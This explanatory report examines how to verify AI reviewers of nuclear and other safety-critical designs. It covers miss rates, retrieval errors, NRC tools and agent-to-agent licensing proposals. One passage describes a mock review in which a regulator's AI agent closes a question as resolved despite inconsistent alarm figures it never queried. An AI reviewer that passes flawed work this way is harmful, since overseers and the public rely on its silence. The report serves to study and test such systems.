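# Verifying AI Reviewers of Safety-Critical Engineering Designs

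## What a design review checks, and how an AI reviewer works

A design review is a planned examination of an engineering design by people or tools other than its author. It is meant to find defects before anyone approves or builds the design. Designs for reactors, aircraft, vehicles and large buildings all go through some form of review.

Engineers and regulators have begun to give parts of this work to AI reviewers. These systems examine a design or safety document and report defects, or places where the design does not comply with a rule. An AI reviewer is built around a large language model, a program that has learned to read and write from large amounts of text. The model works with the instructions it receives, software that looks up passages for it, and a reference library of codes, standards, earlier approvals and test data. All of these components count as part of the reviewer, because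 a fault in any of them can let a defect through.

### One design package, from desk to licence

The nuclear industry writes down its review steps in unusual detail, so a reactor is a convenient example. Suppose an engineer is designing the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. Arndt's *Regulatory Aspects of Containment Leakage Testing* describes it as the last barrier between the plant's main source of radioactivity and the outside world. The design package contains drawings, calculations and a procedure for testing how much air the building leaks.

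The engineer checks the package first and signs it. A colleague then does a peer check, tracing the inputs back to their origin and repeating some of the arithmetic. The colleague adds a second signature and leaves a marked-up copy. Specialists in structures, piping and accident analysis then go through the package together in the formal design review, which produces minutes and a list of actions that someone has to close.

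Companies run these steps differently, but US law sets minimum requirements. The federal quality assurance rule, which CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50* reproduces as amended in March 2026, accepts design reviews, alternate or simplified calculations, and tests as ways of checking a design. People other than the original designers must do the checking, though they may work for the same organisation. Authorised staff must approve documents before release, the company must keep the results of reviews, and later design changes need controls comparable to those on the original design. These requirements may change, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC (2026), proposed in July 2026 to let plant owners choose a different quality assurance framework.

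Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard *Safety Assessment for Facilities and Activities*, the organisation responsible for the plant documents its safety assessment and then has it independently verified, in addition to submitting it to the regulator. The verifiers, who may use different methods from the designers or have separate management or funding, report what they examined and found.

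The regulator's staff then do their own review. They send the applicant written questions (requests for additional information), and the applicant answers in writing, sometimes over several rounds. These exchanges are regular enough that *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) uses the NRC's document database to work out how software agents might conduct them. The staff record their review and the basis for their decision in a safety evaluation (Carte, *NRC R&D Grants*, 2024). The NRC then approves the request, denies it, or approves it with binding conditions.

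Some US applications also go before an independent committee of reactor safety experts. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes a new rule that focuses the committee on novel and safety-significant issues, so routine applications will probably get one fewer review.

Each of these steps relies mostly on documents from earlier steps. A regulator's reviewer rarely repeats every calculation, and if the author and the peer checker both miss a defect, the next reviewer receives it in a document that both have signed.

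### Three questions about one leak rate

In November 1974 Indiana and Michigan Power Company completed a leak test of the containment at Unit 1 of its Donald C. Cook plant, before the unit began operating. The containment was allowed to leak at most 0.25 percent of its air, by weight, per day at a pressure of 12.0 pounds per square inch above atmospheric (psig). The federal test rule lowered the limit for the test to three quarters of that, or 0.1875 percent per day.

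A **compliance check** compares the design, item by item, with the rules that apply to it. Here the reviewer looks up the limit, the pressure and the factor of 0.75, and checks that the test procedure states all three correctly. The procedure fails if it reads 0.1785, or if it gives 0.25 and leaves out the factor.

**Verification** means showing that the design meets its stated requirements. If the leak rate must be below 0.1875, for example, the reviewer has to follow the calculation or test record behind the engineers' figure and decide whether to believe it.

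**Validation** means showing that the requirements and the finished design serve the real need. The leak limit exists to protect people outside the plant after a serious accident. Whether a limit of 0.25 percent at 12.0 psig does that depends on how much radioactivity escapes into the building, how high the pressure rises and how long it stays high. Another plant's technical specifications, on file with the NRC, set a limit of 0.1 percent per day at 42 psig, a pressure above the calculated accident peak. Both plants' figures are genuine, but it would be a defect to use either plant's figures in the other's procedure.

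### Four kinds of defect

The simplest defect is a wrong value, such as the transposed digits above. Wrong values seem to be common. In a slide included in Carte's presentation, Blue Wave AI Labs, which sells a document-checking tool, estimates that about 90 percent of documents contain at least one numerical linkage or formatting error and about 15 percent contain at least one validity error. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to substantive errors, because the company has a commercial interest in high estimates and the larger figure counts formatting errors along with wrong numbers.

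A rule can be broken even when every value is correct. One plant's test programme, also on file with the NRC, sets an allowable leakage rate of 0.1 percent per day and requires the measured rate, as found, to be below it. Before the plant returns to a state that needs a working containment, the rate must be no higher than 0.75 of that limit, or 0.075 percent per day. A reading of 0.08 percent meets the first requirement but not the second. To catch this, a reviewer has to know both requirements and when each applies.

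An omission is harder to find. Dozens of pipes and cables pass through a containment wall, and their valves and seals need their own leak tests. If the author leaves one valve off the test list, a reader who checks the list line by line finds nothing wrong, because every remaining line is still correct.

Language models have particular trouble noticing omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI checkers on notes of medical consultations. They made pairs of notes, one sound and one with a single planted error, and measured how often the checker gave the flawed note the lower score. Guessing would score 0.5. Eight checker designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. They explain that an omission leaves no text to point at. Doctors in a separate planted-error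 study that they cite caught omissions about as often as objective errors, which suggests that the weakness is specific to AI checkers rather than common to all reviewers.

An earlier test, *AbsenceBench* (2025), found that models were worse at spotting omissions when fewer things were missing, which is a problem for design review, where a single valve may be missing. Marking the gaps with placeholders helped considerably. Fox and colleagues could not use placeholders, since a real checker does not know where the gaps are, but they recovered part of the loss by having the model list the facts that ought to appear and then look for each one. This method may suit engineering better than medicine, because engineering codes often supply the list, but it helps less with hazards that no code mentions. The medical results also need to be repeated on engineering documents before anyone relies on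 the exact figures.

The last kind of defect is a wrong assumption that the whole design shares. Suppose the accident analysis underestimates the energy that a burst pipe would release. The calculated peak pressure and the test pressure are then too low, and the leak limit is based on the wrong accident. The documents agree with one another because they all contain the same mistake, so comparing them won't reveal it. A check from outside the package can expose the error, such as a separate calculation that starts from different inputs, or a physical test.

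### How an AI reviewer reads a package

Automated code checking predates language models. According to *Edge-Based Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Autonomous FHWA Bridge Inspection Compliance* (2026), earlier programs compared a digital model of a building with rules that people had translated into machine logic by hand. They were accurate on the rules they contained, but translating the rules took a lot of labour, and the translated rules tended to break when a standard changed. A language model can work from the original text of a rule.

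A language model cannot take in a whole reference library at once. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) lists this limit among the main technical obstacles to using language models for engineering. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software selects a few passages from the library and gives them to the model along with the question.

The process begins with splitting documents into pieces. Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*, describe a structural design system that holds two Chinese codes, one for concrete structures and one for steel. It splits them at headings, then splits any piece longer than 400 characters at line breaks, with an overlap of 50 characters. This step can introduce errors, since a limit may land in one piece and its exception in the next. In *Classifying and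 Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about typhoons in the Philippines. The search missed the passage with the answer because it said only "the country", and the name was in a different piece.

Next the software turns each piece into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same to the question and picks the closest matches. A question about the allowable leak rate at Cook will match the 42 psig plant's specification almost as well as Cook's own. If the search returns the wrong one, the model receives an official number that applies to a different plant. Many systems then use a second model to re-rank the matches and pass on only the top few. Leung and colleagues show a case in which the search found the right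 passage but the re-ranking discarded it.

*MCERF* (Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on these steps, using questions about the 140-page rulebook of a student racing-car competition. One task was to reproduce a rule, given its number, and the score measured how far the words overlapped with the real text. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 0.14 with a simple search over short pieces of text and 0.93 with a search over images of whole pages, which keeps headings and layout intact. On questions about whether a drawing complied with a dimensional rule, the same change raised accuracy only from 0.63 to 0.77, so better retrieval does not fix every error. *MCERF* advises engineers to treat the system as an aid and not as an authority.

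The model then compares the passages with the design and writes its findings. It can misread a passage, get the arithmetic wrong or fill a gap with what it learned in training. Otten and colleagues add that small changes in the wording of the instructions can change the output substantially. In one of Leung's examples, someone asked how much money a company had raised in a certain month. The passages did not include the figure, but the model answered that the company had raised none. A reviewer that makes the same mistake will report that no requirement exists when it has only failed to find one.

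Some newer systems search repeatedly. *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one that browses the contents of a reactor's safety analysis report, reads sections and runs keyword searches, choosing each step based on what it has collected so far. It answered 81.5 percent of 200 questions correctly. A version with the same documents and tools that ignored the evidence it had collected when choosing its next step answered 43.5 percent correctly. Repeated searching also adds another possible source of error, because the model decides when it has read enough.

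The output usually includes citations, which let a person check a finding against its source, but they are a limited safeguard. For 38 of Jeon's 200 questions, the graders accepted answers that the retrieved passages did not fully support, so the model had apparently drawn on something else. The structural design system searches for a clause to cite only when a detailing check fails, so a passed check has no such citation for a person to follow up.

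### Why a miss is worse than a false alarm

A false alarm is a report of a defect that doesn't exist. It takes someone's time, but the report prompts that person to look. Jeon's system drew 7,391 links between passages and labelled three as violations. The NRC had already certified the design, and none of the three turned out to be a design deficiency. Two marked equipment deliberately excluded from a seismic requirement, and one marked partial conformance with a review standard. An engineer could settle all three fairly quickly, but nobody is going to work through the other 7,388 links.

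A miss produces no such prompt. It becomes an escaped defect, meaning a defect in the reviewed material that the review did not report, and moves on to the next step with one more approval. False alarms can also let defects through if there are so many that people stop reading them. But a miss is more dangerous because when an automated reviewer reports nothing, people tend to accept that without much checking of their own.

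A high overall score is weak evidence that a reviewer catches defects. In Jeon's test, the correct answer to 98 percent of the questions that called for a judgment was "yes", because a safety report describes a design that its owner believes to be compliant. A program that always answered "yes" would have matched nearly all of those verdicts without catching any defects. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the test does little to distinguish between systems.

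What silence is worth can be worked out. Let *p* be the share of documents that contain a defect, *m* the miss rate (here, the share of defective documents that the reviewer passes) and *f* the share of sound documents on which it raises a false alarm. The chance that a document still contains a defect after the reviewer has reported nothing is

*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

The better detector of omissions in Fox's study flagged 36.9 percent of the flawed notes, missed the other 63.1 percent, and had a false alarm rate of 6.2 percent. Suppose that one document in ten has an omission. If that detector doesn't flag a document, the chance that it has an omission falls only from 10 percent to about 7 percent. Its flags are more useful, because about four in ten would be real and a person would look at all of them. For an unflagged document to have only a one in a thousand chance of an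 omission, the miss rate would have to be below 1 percent.

A particular AI reviewer might do far better than these numbers, or somewhat worse, on reactor calculations or bridge drawings. An engineer deciding whether to skip a page because the reviewer reported nothing on it needs to know which. The practical question is what evidence would justify relying on the absence of reported defects, for that kind of defect and document.

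## The jobs AI reviewers are being given

How strong that evidence must be depends on what people do with the result. If a search tool overlooks a leak limit, the engineer who ran the search may still remember it. If an AI reviewer approves a test procedure with the wrong limit and nobody reads the procedure again, the error reaches the plant. The table orders the jobs by how much of the reading they leave to people, starting with those that leave nearly all of it.

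| Job | What a miss causes | Who could still catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding documents | An engineer works without a relevant rule, precedent or test result | Anyone who knows that the document exists or searches another way |
| Checking completeness | A review starts on an application with a part missing | Technical reviewers, if the missing part belongs to somebody's section |
| Sorting items by depth of review | A section with a serious defect gets a light review | The person who does the light review |
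| First-pass findings | The list of findings leaves out a defect | An engineer who reads the whole document as well as the list |
| Second reviewer | A defect that the first reviewer missed moves on | The regulator, or a later test |
| Sole reviewer | The defect enters the approved design | Nobody, until an inspection, a test or an accident reveals it |

A tool's place on the ladder depends on what people stop reading when they use it, whatever its supplier calls it. An engineer who reads a whole calculation alongside the AI's findings is using the tool for first-pass findings, but if a colleague reads only the findings, the same tool becomes the sole reviewer of everything it didn't flag.

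### Finding documents and checking completeness

In August 2026 the company Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, a virtual assistant for US nuclear plants. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), NIVA uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer questions, and searches operating-experience records by meaning as well as by keyword. Atomic Canyon trained the underlying search models on more than 53 million pages of NRC data. Early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors.

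Suppose an engineer asks whether a certain type of valve has ever stuck, and the search misses the only report of it. The engineer may conclude that it never has, unless a colleague remembers the event or someone searches again in different words.

Agencies outside the nuclear industry also use AI to find material for reviewers. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* describes a pilot that the US patent office began in October 2025, in which an AI tool ranks up to ten earlier documents for each application before an examiner receives it. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) check factory inspection reports against a list of criteria, which requires reading whole sections several times. The agency's AI tool extracts the sentences relevant to each criterion and puts them in the reviewers' usual spreadsheet.

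Staff used keyword search to help build the FDA tool's reference examples from 500 randomly chosen reports. The tool could miss a sentence that describes a problem in unusual words, and a reviewer who reads only the extracts would never see it. Neither agency uses these tools to review engineering designs, so they provide evidence about search but little about finding design defects.

The next job is checking completeness. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, offers its members a tool called a document compliance check. Slider and Voelsing (2025), in *Nuclear Industry Use of AI*, explain that it collects the regulatory requirements for an application and assesses how well a draft addresses each one. The engineering firm Jensen Hughes built the tool. Miller (2025), in *From Buzzword to Bottom Line*, describes how it works. A user uploads the regulations, a language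 model extracts the key requirements, and the user edits and saves the list. The user then uploads the draft submittal, and the tool compares it with the list.

Working from a list should help, since Fox and colleagues' checkers caught more omissions when they first listed what should be present. But here a language model also writes the list. If it leaves out a requirement and the user doesn't notice, the tool won't check the draft for that requirement, and a saved list will repeat the omission in every later application. The check therefore depends heavily on the person who edits the list. Miller reports that younger staff readily adopted a question-answering tool, which made up for knowledge they didn't yet have, while older staff hesitated to accept its answers. So the people most willing to use the tool may be the least able to notice a missing requirement.

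According to Slider and Voelsing, the institute planned a six-month pilot to learn how comfortable members are with AI in licensing work, whether they prefer fixed workflows to open-ended chatbots, how much value users get and what the tool costs to run. A pilot could answer all these questions without anyone counting the requirements the tool missed. The institute does not appear to have published results.

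The regulator may still catch what is missed at this stage, but it may be using AI for the same job. *NRC's AI Journey* (Flanders and Sall, 2025) lists the acceptance review among the agency's AI projects for 2026. In that review, the NRC decides whether an application contains enough for the technical review to begin. Technical reviewers will probably notice a missing chapter, but they are less likely to notice a missing interaction between two chapters, because neither chapter's reviewer is responsible for it.

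### Sorting sections by depth of review

The NRC's chatbot, SimplifAI, went into service in August 2025. It runs on an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents instead of the web, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). Most of the agency's AI uses were still pilots in March 2026.

One use is in reviews of power uprates, licence changes that let a plant run at higher power. Nakanishi, a branch chief at the NRC, describes the work in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*. An uprate review covers about 120 technical areas and involves 17 branches, and the NRC wants to finish each review in less than 12 months. To save time, staff grade the areas and review some more deeply than others.

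In Nakanishi's sample prompt for this grading, the user asks SimplifAI to put each numbered section of an application into bin 1, 2 or 3 using the NRC's guidance, explain each choice and name the criterion behind it. The prompt belongs to a version of SimplifAI for project managers, which Nakanishi describes as useful for routine, administrative tasks such as preparing for kickoff meetings.

Sorting determines how much human attention each section gets, though it looks administrative because it doesn't assess whether the design is safe. NRC's *Efficiency in Motion* (2026) credits the graded approach with reducing review effort, and that reduction has to come from the sections that people read less closely.

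The effect of a bad sort is easy to estimate. Suppose that a full review misses 20 percent of defective sections and a light review misses 80 percent. If *s* is the share of defective sections that the sorter sends to light review, the share that escapes is

0.2(1 − *s*) + 0.8*s* = 0.2 + 0.6*s*.

The share of defects that escape rises from 20 percent when *s* is zero to 40 percent when *s* is one third. The sorter has doubled the number of escaped defects without making any false statement about the design. These miss rates are invented, but the result will be similar wherever a light review catches far fewer defects than a full one.

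Sorting errors also tend to stay hidden when SimplifAI sends a difficult section to light review, because the person who could have recognised the difficulty spends less time on it. If it sends a simple section to full review, a specialist will soon notice the wasted effort.

A defect can even make a model more likely to put a section in the wrong review category. Raising reactor power generally increases the energy released into the containment building after a pipe break, and so raises the peak pressure there. If an uprate application omits this effect from its containment section, it will describe little change there, and a model that reads the description may reasonably conclude that the section needs little review.

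People who sort by hand can make the same mistake, but they may know from experience that uprates affect containment pressure. Also, 17 branches are unlikely to misread the guidance in the same way, whereas a model using a single prompt can repeat one misreading in every application. The explanations that Nakanishi's prompt requires help if a specialist in each area reads them. A project manager can check that the model cited a real criterion, but may not know enough about containment to see that it chose the wrong one.

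### First-pass findings from precedents and old questions

SimplifAI also has a version for technical reviewers. It compares an application with precedents, checks it against questions the NRC asked in earlier reviews, extracts information from the plant's existing licence and supplies templates for the technical evaluation. Nakanishi describes staff from the reactor and containment branches testing prompts on current applications.

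Old questions are a good source of checks because each one records something an experienced reviewer thought was missing or unclear, but they are little help in finding problems nobody has asked about. The NRC seems aware of this, because Nakanishi says staff are re-examining which questions are still necessary. Similarly, if a precedent contains an undetected error, comparing a new application with it won't reveal the same error. The comparison also has to allow for differences between plants, such as their leak test pressures.

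Testing on live applications shows staff whether the findings are useful and how many are false alarms, but not the miss rate, because nobody has a full list of the defects in a live application. Idaho National Laboratory's evaluation uses known defects, so it is closer to the kind of test needed to measure a miss rate.

First-pass findings carry little risk if the engineer still reads the whole document. The risk arises when the engineer saves time by reading less. Suppose an engineer working alone misses 30 percent of defects and an AI reviewer misses 40 percent. If the engineer reads everything and then the AI's list, they should miss fewer than 30 percent. If they read only the passages the AI flagged, they will miss at least 40 percent, which is worse than using no AI. Nakanishi insists that SimplifAI must always be an assistance tool with a human in the loop, but both ways of working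 meet that condition.

By June 2026 the NRC was reporting faster reviews, according to its chief data officer, Basia Sall, in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026). Whether the reviews stayed as thorough depends on how the time was saved. Faster searches and less retyping don't reduce safety, but less reading might.

### Agents that settle questions between themselves

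*Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, by researchers at Argonne National Laboratory, goes further and proposes that the NRC and the applicant each have an AI agent. The two agents would exchange questions and answers through a shared, permanent record. The researchers estimate that this would shorten a reactor design review by 65 percent, from 42 months to 15, and reduce its labour cost by 50 to 77 percent.

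A formal NRC question now takes 60 to 90 days per cycle. The proposal would keep formal questions but require a named official to sign each one before the NRC issues it. An official would also have to sign the safety evaluation. Simpler factual questions would go through a lighter channel that needs no signature, though staff could watch the record and step in at any time. The regulator's agent decides whether an answer on that channel is good enough, and it is the only reviewer of that answer unless someone is watching.

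The researchers tried this in a mock review of software that monitors a sodium purification loop. The regulator's agent asked for the settings of an alarm test. The applicant's agent replied that the false alarm probability was 1 percent, that the test used a moving window of 100 samples at one sample per second, and that there would be less than one false alarm a day. The exchange took less than two minutes and was closed as resolved after one follow-up question about detection times and validation.

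The regulator's agent should have asked a follow-up question about those figures. A day contains 864 windows of 100 seconds, so if each window counts as a separate test with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the system should average between eight and nine false alarms a day. There may be a good explanation, such as an extra condition before an alarm sounds, but the agent did not ask for one. The applicant's agent also offered a validation report, which the regulator's agent did not request before the question was closed.

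In a second exchange, the regulator's agent did better. It asked about software validation, learned that the formal test reports were unfinished and lacked an independent quality review, and drafted a formal question for a human to approve. One mock review can show that the message system works, but it is too few to estimate how often the agent would accept a bad answer.

The projected savings also need careful reading. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* starts from 4,000 questions at about 89 hours each and $250 an hour, or roughly $89 million. It then assumes how much of that labour AI could replace, and labels these rates as author estimates. In the middle scenario, AI replaces 72 percent of the work on complex questions, which need deep engineering analysis. These questions supply about $49 million of the $61 million saved. Routine and standard questions,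 the quick factual exchanges that the demonstration shows working, supply under $3 million, or about 4 percent. Nearly all the rest requires AI to do most of the difficult engineering work.

Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, supports the proposal with the finding that 95 percent of interactions had no blocking issue. A blocking issue means the applicant must wait for something from others, such as NRC guidance or a vendor's data. A hard question that the applicant can answer alone is not a blocking issue, so the 95 percent does not measure how many questions are easy. Dave also compares the projected $28 million and 15 months with the $500 million and seven years of an earlier application by the reactor company NuScale. The $89 million baseline is the fairer comparison, because the $500 million was what NuScale spent on completing its whole application.

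The 15-month schedule also depends on human specialists clearing three drafts a day on first-of-a-kind questions. At half that speed, the proposal's formula gives nearly 18 months, which uses up almost all the margin before the government's deadline. That would put pressure on the specialists to sign quickly.

### A licence chapter drafted in a day

The US Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that Gordian, an AI tool from the company Everstar, had produced a 208-page document for a reactor licence application in one day. A team typically needs four to six weeks. Gordian converted a safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor, written for the department's own approval process, into the form the NRC requires.

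In this demonstration, Gordian drafted a document rather than reviewing one, though it also pointed out missing information in its sources. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), a human expert then checked the draft and judged it to be what one would expect of a "Revision 0", a first issue that still needs work. A spokesperson for the department said the tool needed to get better at distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating ranges.

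Suppose operators normally keep a coolant between 700 and 750 °C, and the safety analysis shows that the reactor can tolerate 800 °C. A draft that gives 800 °C as the top of the operating range contains a serious mistake, because it removes the margin between normal running and the limit. Both numbers are in the source document, so a reviewer has to know what each one is for to catch the mistake, because checking only that each has a valid citation won't reveal it.

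Drafting by AI adds to the reviewers' work. A reader who checks 20 pages a day needs more than ten working days for a document that took one day to produce. No human author worked through each number while writing the draft, so the reviewer is the first person to check them. The prose may also be just as fluent where the content is wrong, which removes one of the signs reviewers use to decide where to look harder.

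Estimates of the net effect differ. Experts who assessed another AI-written chapter for the National Reactor Innovation Center's *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) found it acceptable as a first draft and expected the method to cut the effort of writing such documents by about half. That saving is large but much smaller than the fall from weeks to a day, presumably because people still have to check and correct the text. Critics expect thorough checking to take longer than writing without AI. A count of reviewers' hours from first draft to accepted document would be better evidence than either forecast.

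The department wants to shift experts from writing documents to refining and reviewing them. It also plans an AI reviewer that checks AI-written documents against NRC guidance, and a scoring method that gives each document a confidence grade. The AI reviewer is an extra check if the expert still reads the whole document, but it becomes the sole reviewer of any pages the expert skips because of a high grade.

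Such conversions may become more common. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies support their applications with data from reactor demonstrations at the energy and defence departments, according to Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026). More applicants will then want to turn government safety documents into NRC ones.

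### The dispute over AI in licensing

Supporters of AI in licensing point first to the workload. NuScale's application drew more than 4,000 NRC questions and took 2 million hours of labour. The NRC cannot solve this quickly by hiring, since it took 148 days on average to fill a post in fiscal 2023. Other regulators have backlogs too. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* notes that nearly 2,000 drug factories were overdue for FDA safety inspections in 2024.

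A 2024 act required the NRC to speed up its reviews, and Roll Call's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission updates processes to meet new demands* (2026) describes the agency rewriting its processes to comply. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which according to the NRC requires fixed deadlines of no more than 12 or 18 months for its evaluations and approvals. Two months later, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Atomic Canyon announced a plan to automate parts of the review process, which Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) reported alongside the order. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews* links changes in how the NRC reviews power uprates to both the order and an expected increase in uprates.

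Another argument for AI reviewers is safety. The Department of Energy's spokesperson told Nuclear News that Gordian can find missing and inconsistent information that several rounds of human review might miss. This is plausible, because people are bad at the tedious work of comparing every figure in a long document with every other. But the spokesperson didn't say how many such problems Gordian had found, or how it compared with human reviewers who had the same documents.

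Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) reject the whole approach in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute. They argue that licensing exists so that the people responsible for a plant understand its risks and can control them, and that the documents record that understanding. An engineer who writes a safety argument has to work out what can fail, compare ways of preventing it and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. If a model writes the argument, the company gets the document without doing that thinking. Small errors can then spread through later decisions, and human review won't reliably catch them, because people tend to trust automated output and errors are harder to see in convincing text.

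Some of the evidence Guerra and Khlaaf cite is dated. In one test, GPT-4o and a Claude model answered fewer than half of a set of short factual questions correctly, and in another study, AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower. Those results come from models of 2024 and early 2025, and the models in the factual test answered from memory, whereas SimplifAI and Gordian work from supplied documents. Stronger evidence comes from a 2025 NASA literature review, which found no studies of how automation affects the people who supervise safety arguments and concluded that automation changes the human's role in ways that might set the human up to fail. Better models do not remove that risk and may increase it, since people check less when errors are rare.

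Supporters' best reply is that most of this argument concerns writing safety cases. An AI that reviews a safety case after the engineers have finished it doesn't replace their reasoning. If it finds a transposed digit or an overlooked valve, the engineers understand their plant a little better. Reviews also involve a lot of searching and cross-checking that teaches people little. Where the law fixes the deadline, the alternative to an AI reviewer may be fewer human hours per page and no extra reader.

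Guerra and Khlaaf answer this by objecting to the deadlines themselves, which they call contrived. A reviewer with too little time is most likely to accept what the software reports, so the time pressure that makes AI attractive also weakens the human check meant to make it safe. The deadlines don't clearly require AI either. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* reports that NRC process changes made without AI cut staff hours by 35 percent and schedules by 40 percent for operating reactors' licensing actions. NRC's *Licensing efficiencies* lists a construction permit review for TerraPower's Kemmerer plant that took 18 months instead of the planned 27.

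The objection seems strong against AI that drafts safety arguments and AI as sole reviewer, but it is weak against AI used for document search or as an additional reader who replaces nobody. An additional reader saves no time, however, and backlogs and deadlines push agencies and companies towards uses where people read less. Knowing the AI's miss rate matters most for those uses.

### What to decide before going on

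Before anyone tests an AI reviewer, the person responsible for the review should write down its job. "Assists with uprate reviews" is too vague to test. "Compares each containment section with the plant's current licence and lists every changed value" is specific enough that a tester can insert changed values and count how many the tool finds.

The same document should name the uses that are excluded. For an uprate, these might include assigning sections to lighter review, closing a question to the applicant, and drafting the safety evaluation that the tool will later help to check. Exclusions matter because people come to rely on tools for more consequential jobs without any formal decision. For example, a reviewer who has found a tool's list reliable for six months may stop reading beyond it, which changes the tool's job. Whether a tool's work could ever count as the independent verification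 that regulations require is a separate legal question.

The third entry is the name, or at least the post, of whoever looks at the items the AI does not flag. Nicholas Buggs, the NRC's chief enterprise architect, says in FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* that experts are "always looking at the outputs". That will catch false alarms and badly reasoned findings. But the outputs don't include missed defects, so someone also has to read material on which the tool reported nothing. For the uprate, a containment specialist could fully review a random selection of the lightly graded sections without first seeing the AI's bins or explanations. If nobody has time to do that, the plan should list the AI as the sole reviewer of those sections.

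## How many defects human reviewers miss

Human miss rates, like SimplifAI's miss rate on live applications, are hard to measure because nobody has a full list of the defects. If three engineers report 12 defects in a containment package, they may have found 12 out of 13 or 12 out of 40.

A design defect can go unnoticed for decades. In September 1997 an NRC inspection team found a design problem in the containments of both units at Cook, the plant with the 1974 leak test. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Longstanding Nuclear Safety Impairments*, the problem had existed since the reactors began operating more than two decades before. Both units shut down, and the first to restart took 2.8 years. Anyone scoring the original reviewers in 1996 would not have counted this defect.

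Evaluating an AI reviewer requires knowing how many defects human reviewers miss. Even a miss rate of 30 percent would be an improvement if the people now doing the job miss 40 percent.

### Getting round the missing total

One way to measure how many defects reviewers miss is to plant known errors in a document, give it to reviewers who don't know where the errors are, and count how many they report. The miss rate for the planted defects is then exact, apart from chance variation. These are laboratory data, even when the reviewers are professionals. Planted defects may not resemble natural ones, and people who know they are being tested may read more carefully than they would on an ordinary working day.

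Another way to estimate how many defects reviewers miss is to collect the accidents and failures a plant has had in the years since a review and check whether the reviewers predicted them. These defects are certainly real, but the record is slow to build and incomplete, because a defect may remain in a plant for decades before anything triggers it. Ott and Marchaterre (1981) proposed using the US record of serious reactor accidents involving a design inadequacy to estimate how often accidents of still unknown types would occur.

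The third method requires a second review team, but no planted defects and no long wait. The two teams examine the same design independently, and someone compares their lists of defects. Biologists use the same idea, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some, tag and release them, and later check what share of a new catch has tags.

Suppose the first team finds *N*₁ items, the second finds *N*₂, and *N*₁₂ are on both lists. The second team has found a share *N*₁₂ / *N*₁ of the first team's items. If it is equally good at finding everything else, it has found the same share of the unknown total *N*, so *N*₂ / *N* = *N*₁₂ / *N*₁, and

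*N* = *N*₁ × *N*₂ / *N*₁₂.

If one team lists 20 items and another lists 30, with 15 in common, the estimated total is 40. The first team has found half of these and the second three quarters. Together they have found 35 different items, so about five remain unfound.

### Two contractors and one set of requirements

In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome applied this formula to a British defence project. The Ministry of Defence was funding two contractors to develop competing designs for equipment on a land-based mobile platform. Each contractor kept a hazard log, a list of ways the equipment could cause harm. Both worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and they spent almost the same effort on three related safety tasks, 344 and 350 hours.

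An independent safety auditor compared the two logs halfway through the phase. A different auditor, who had not seen the first comparison, did the same at the end. The midpoint has two sets of figures because the customer was considering enhancements, later abandoned, that had their own hazards.

| | Midpoint, with enhancements | Midpoint, without them | End of phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards listed by contractor 1 | 46 | 45 | 40 |
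| Hazards listed by contractor 2 | 40 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found in all | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 83.6 | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Share found by contractor 1 | 55% | 67% | 85% |
| Share found by contractor 2 | 48% | 49% | 88% |

At the midpoint, with the enhancements included, each contractor had found roughly half of an estimated 84 hazards, and about 20 were on neither list. The people doing the work were experienced and worked on safety full time, but the hazards they missed were ordinary. For example, only one contractor listed excessive vibration, and only the other listed inadequate ventilation.

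By the end, each had apparently found 85 to 88 percent, and Caseley and colleagues suggest that the process had matured. That is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because the number of different hazards on the two lists, without the enhancements, fell from 56 to 46. Better searching adds hazards to a list, so something else must have removed at least ten. The contractors may have merged entries or designed hazards out, or the second auditor may have matched entries more generously than the first.

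Matching hazard entries takes judgement. "Exposure to excessive noise" and "high audible noise level" look like the same hazard, but only the second covers the risk that loud equipment gives away a soldier's position. In another case, one contractor had separate entries for a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications, while the other had written only "human error". An auditor could count that as one match, three or none.

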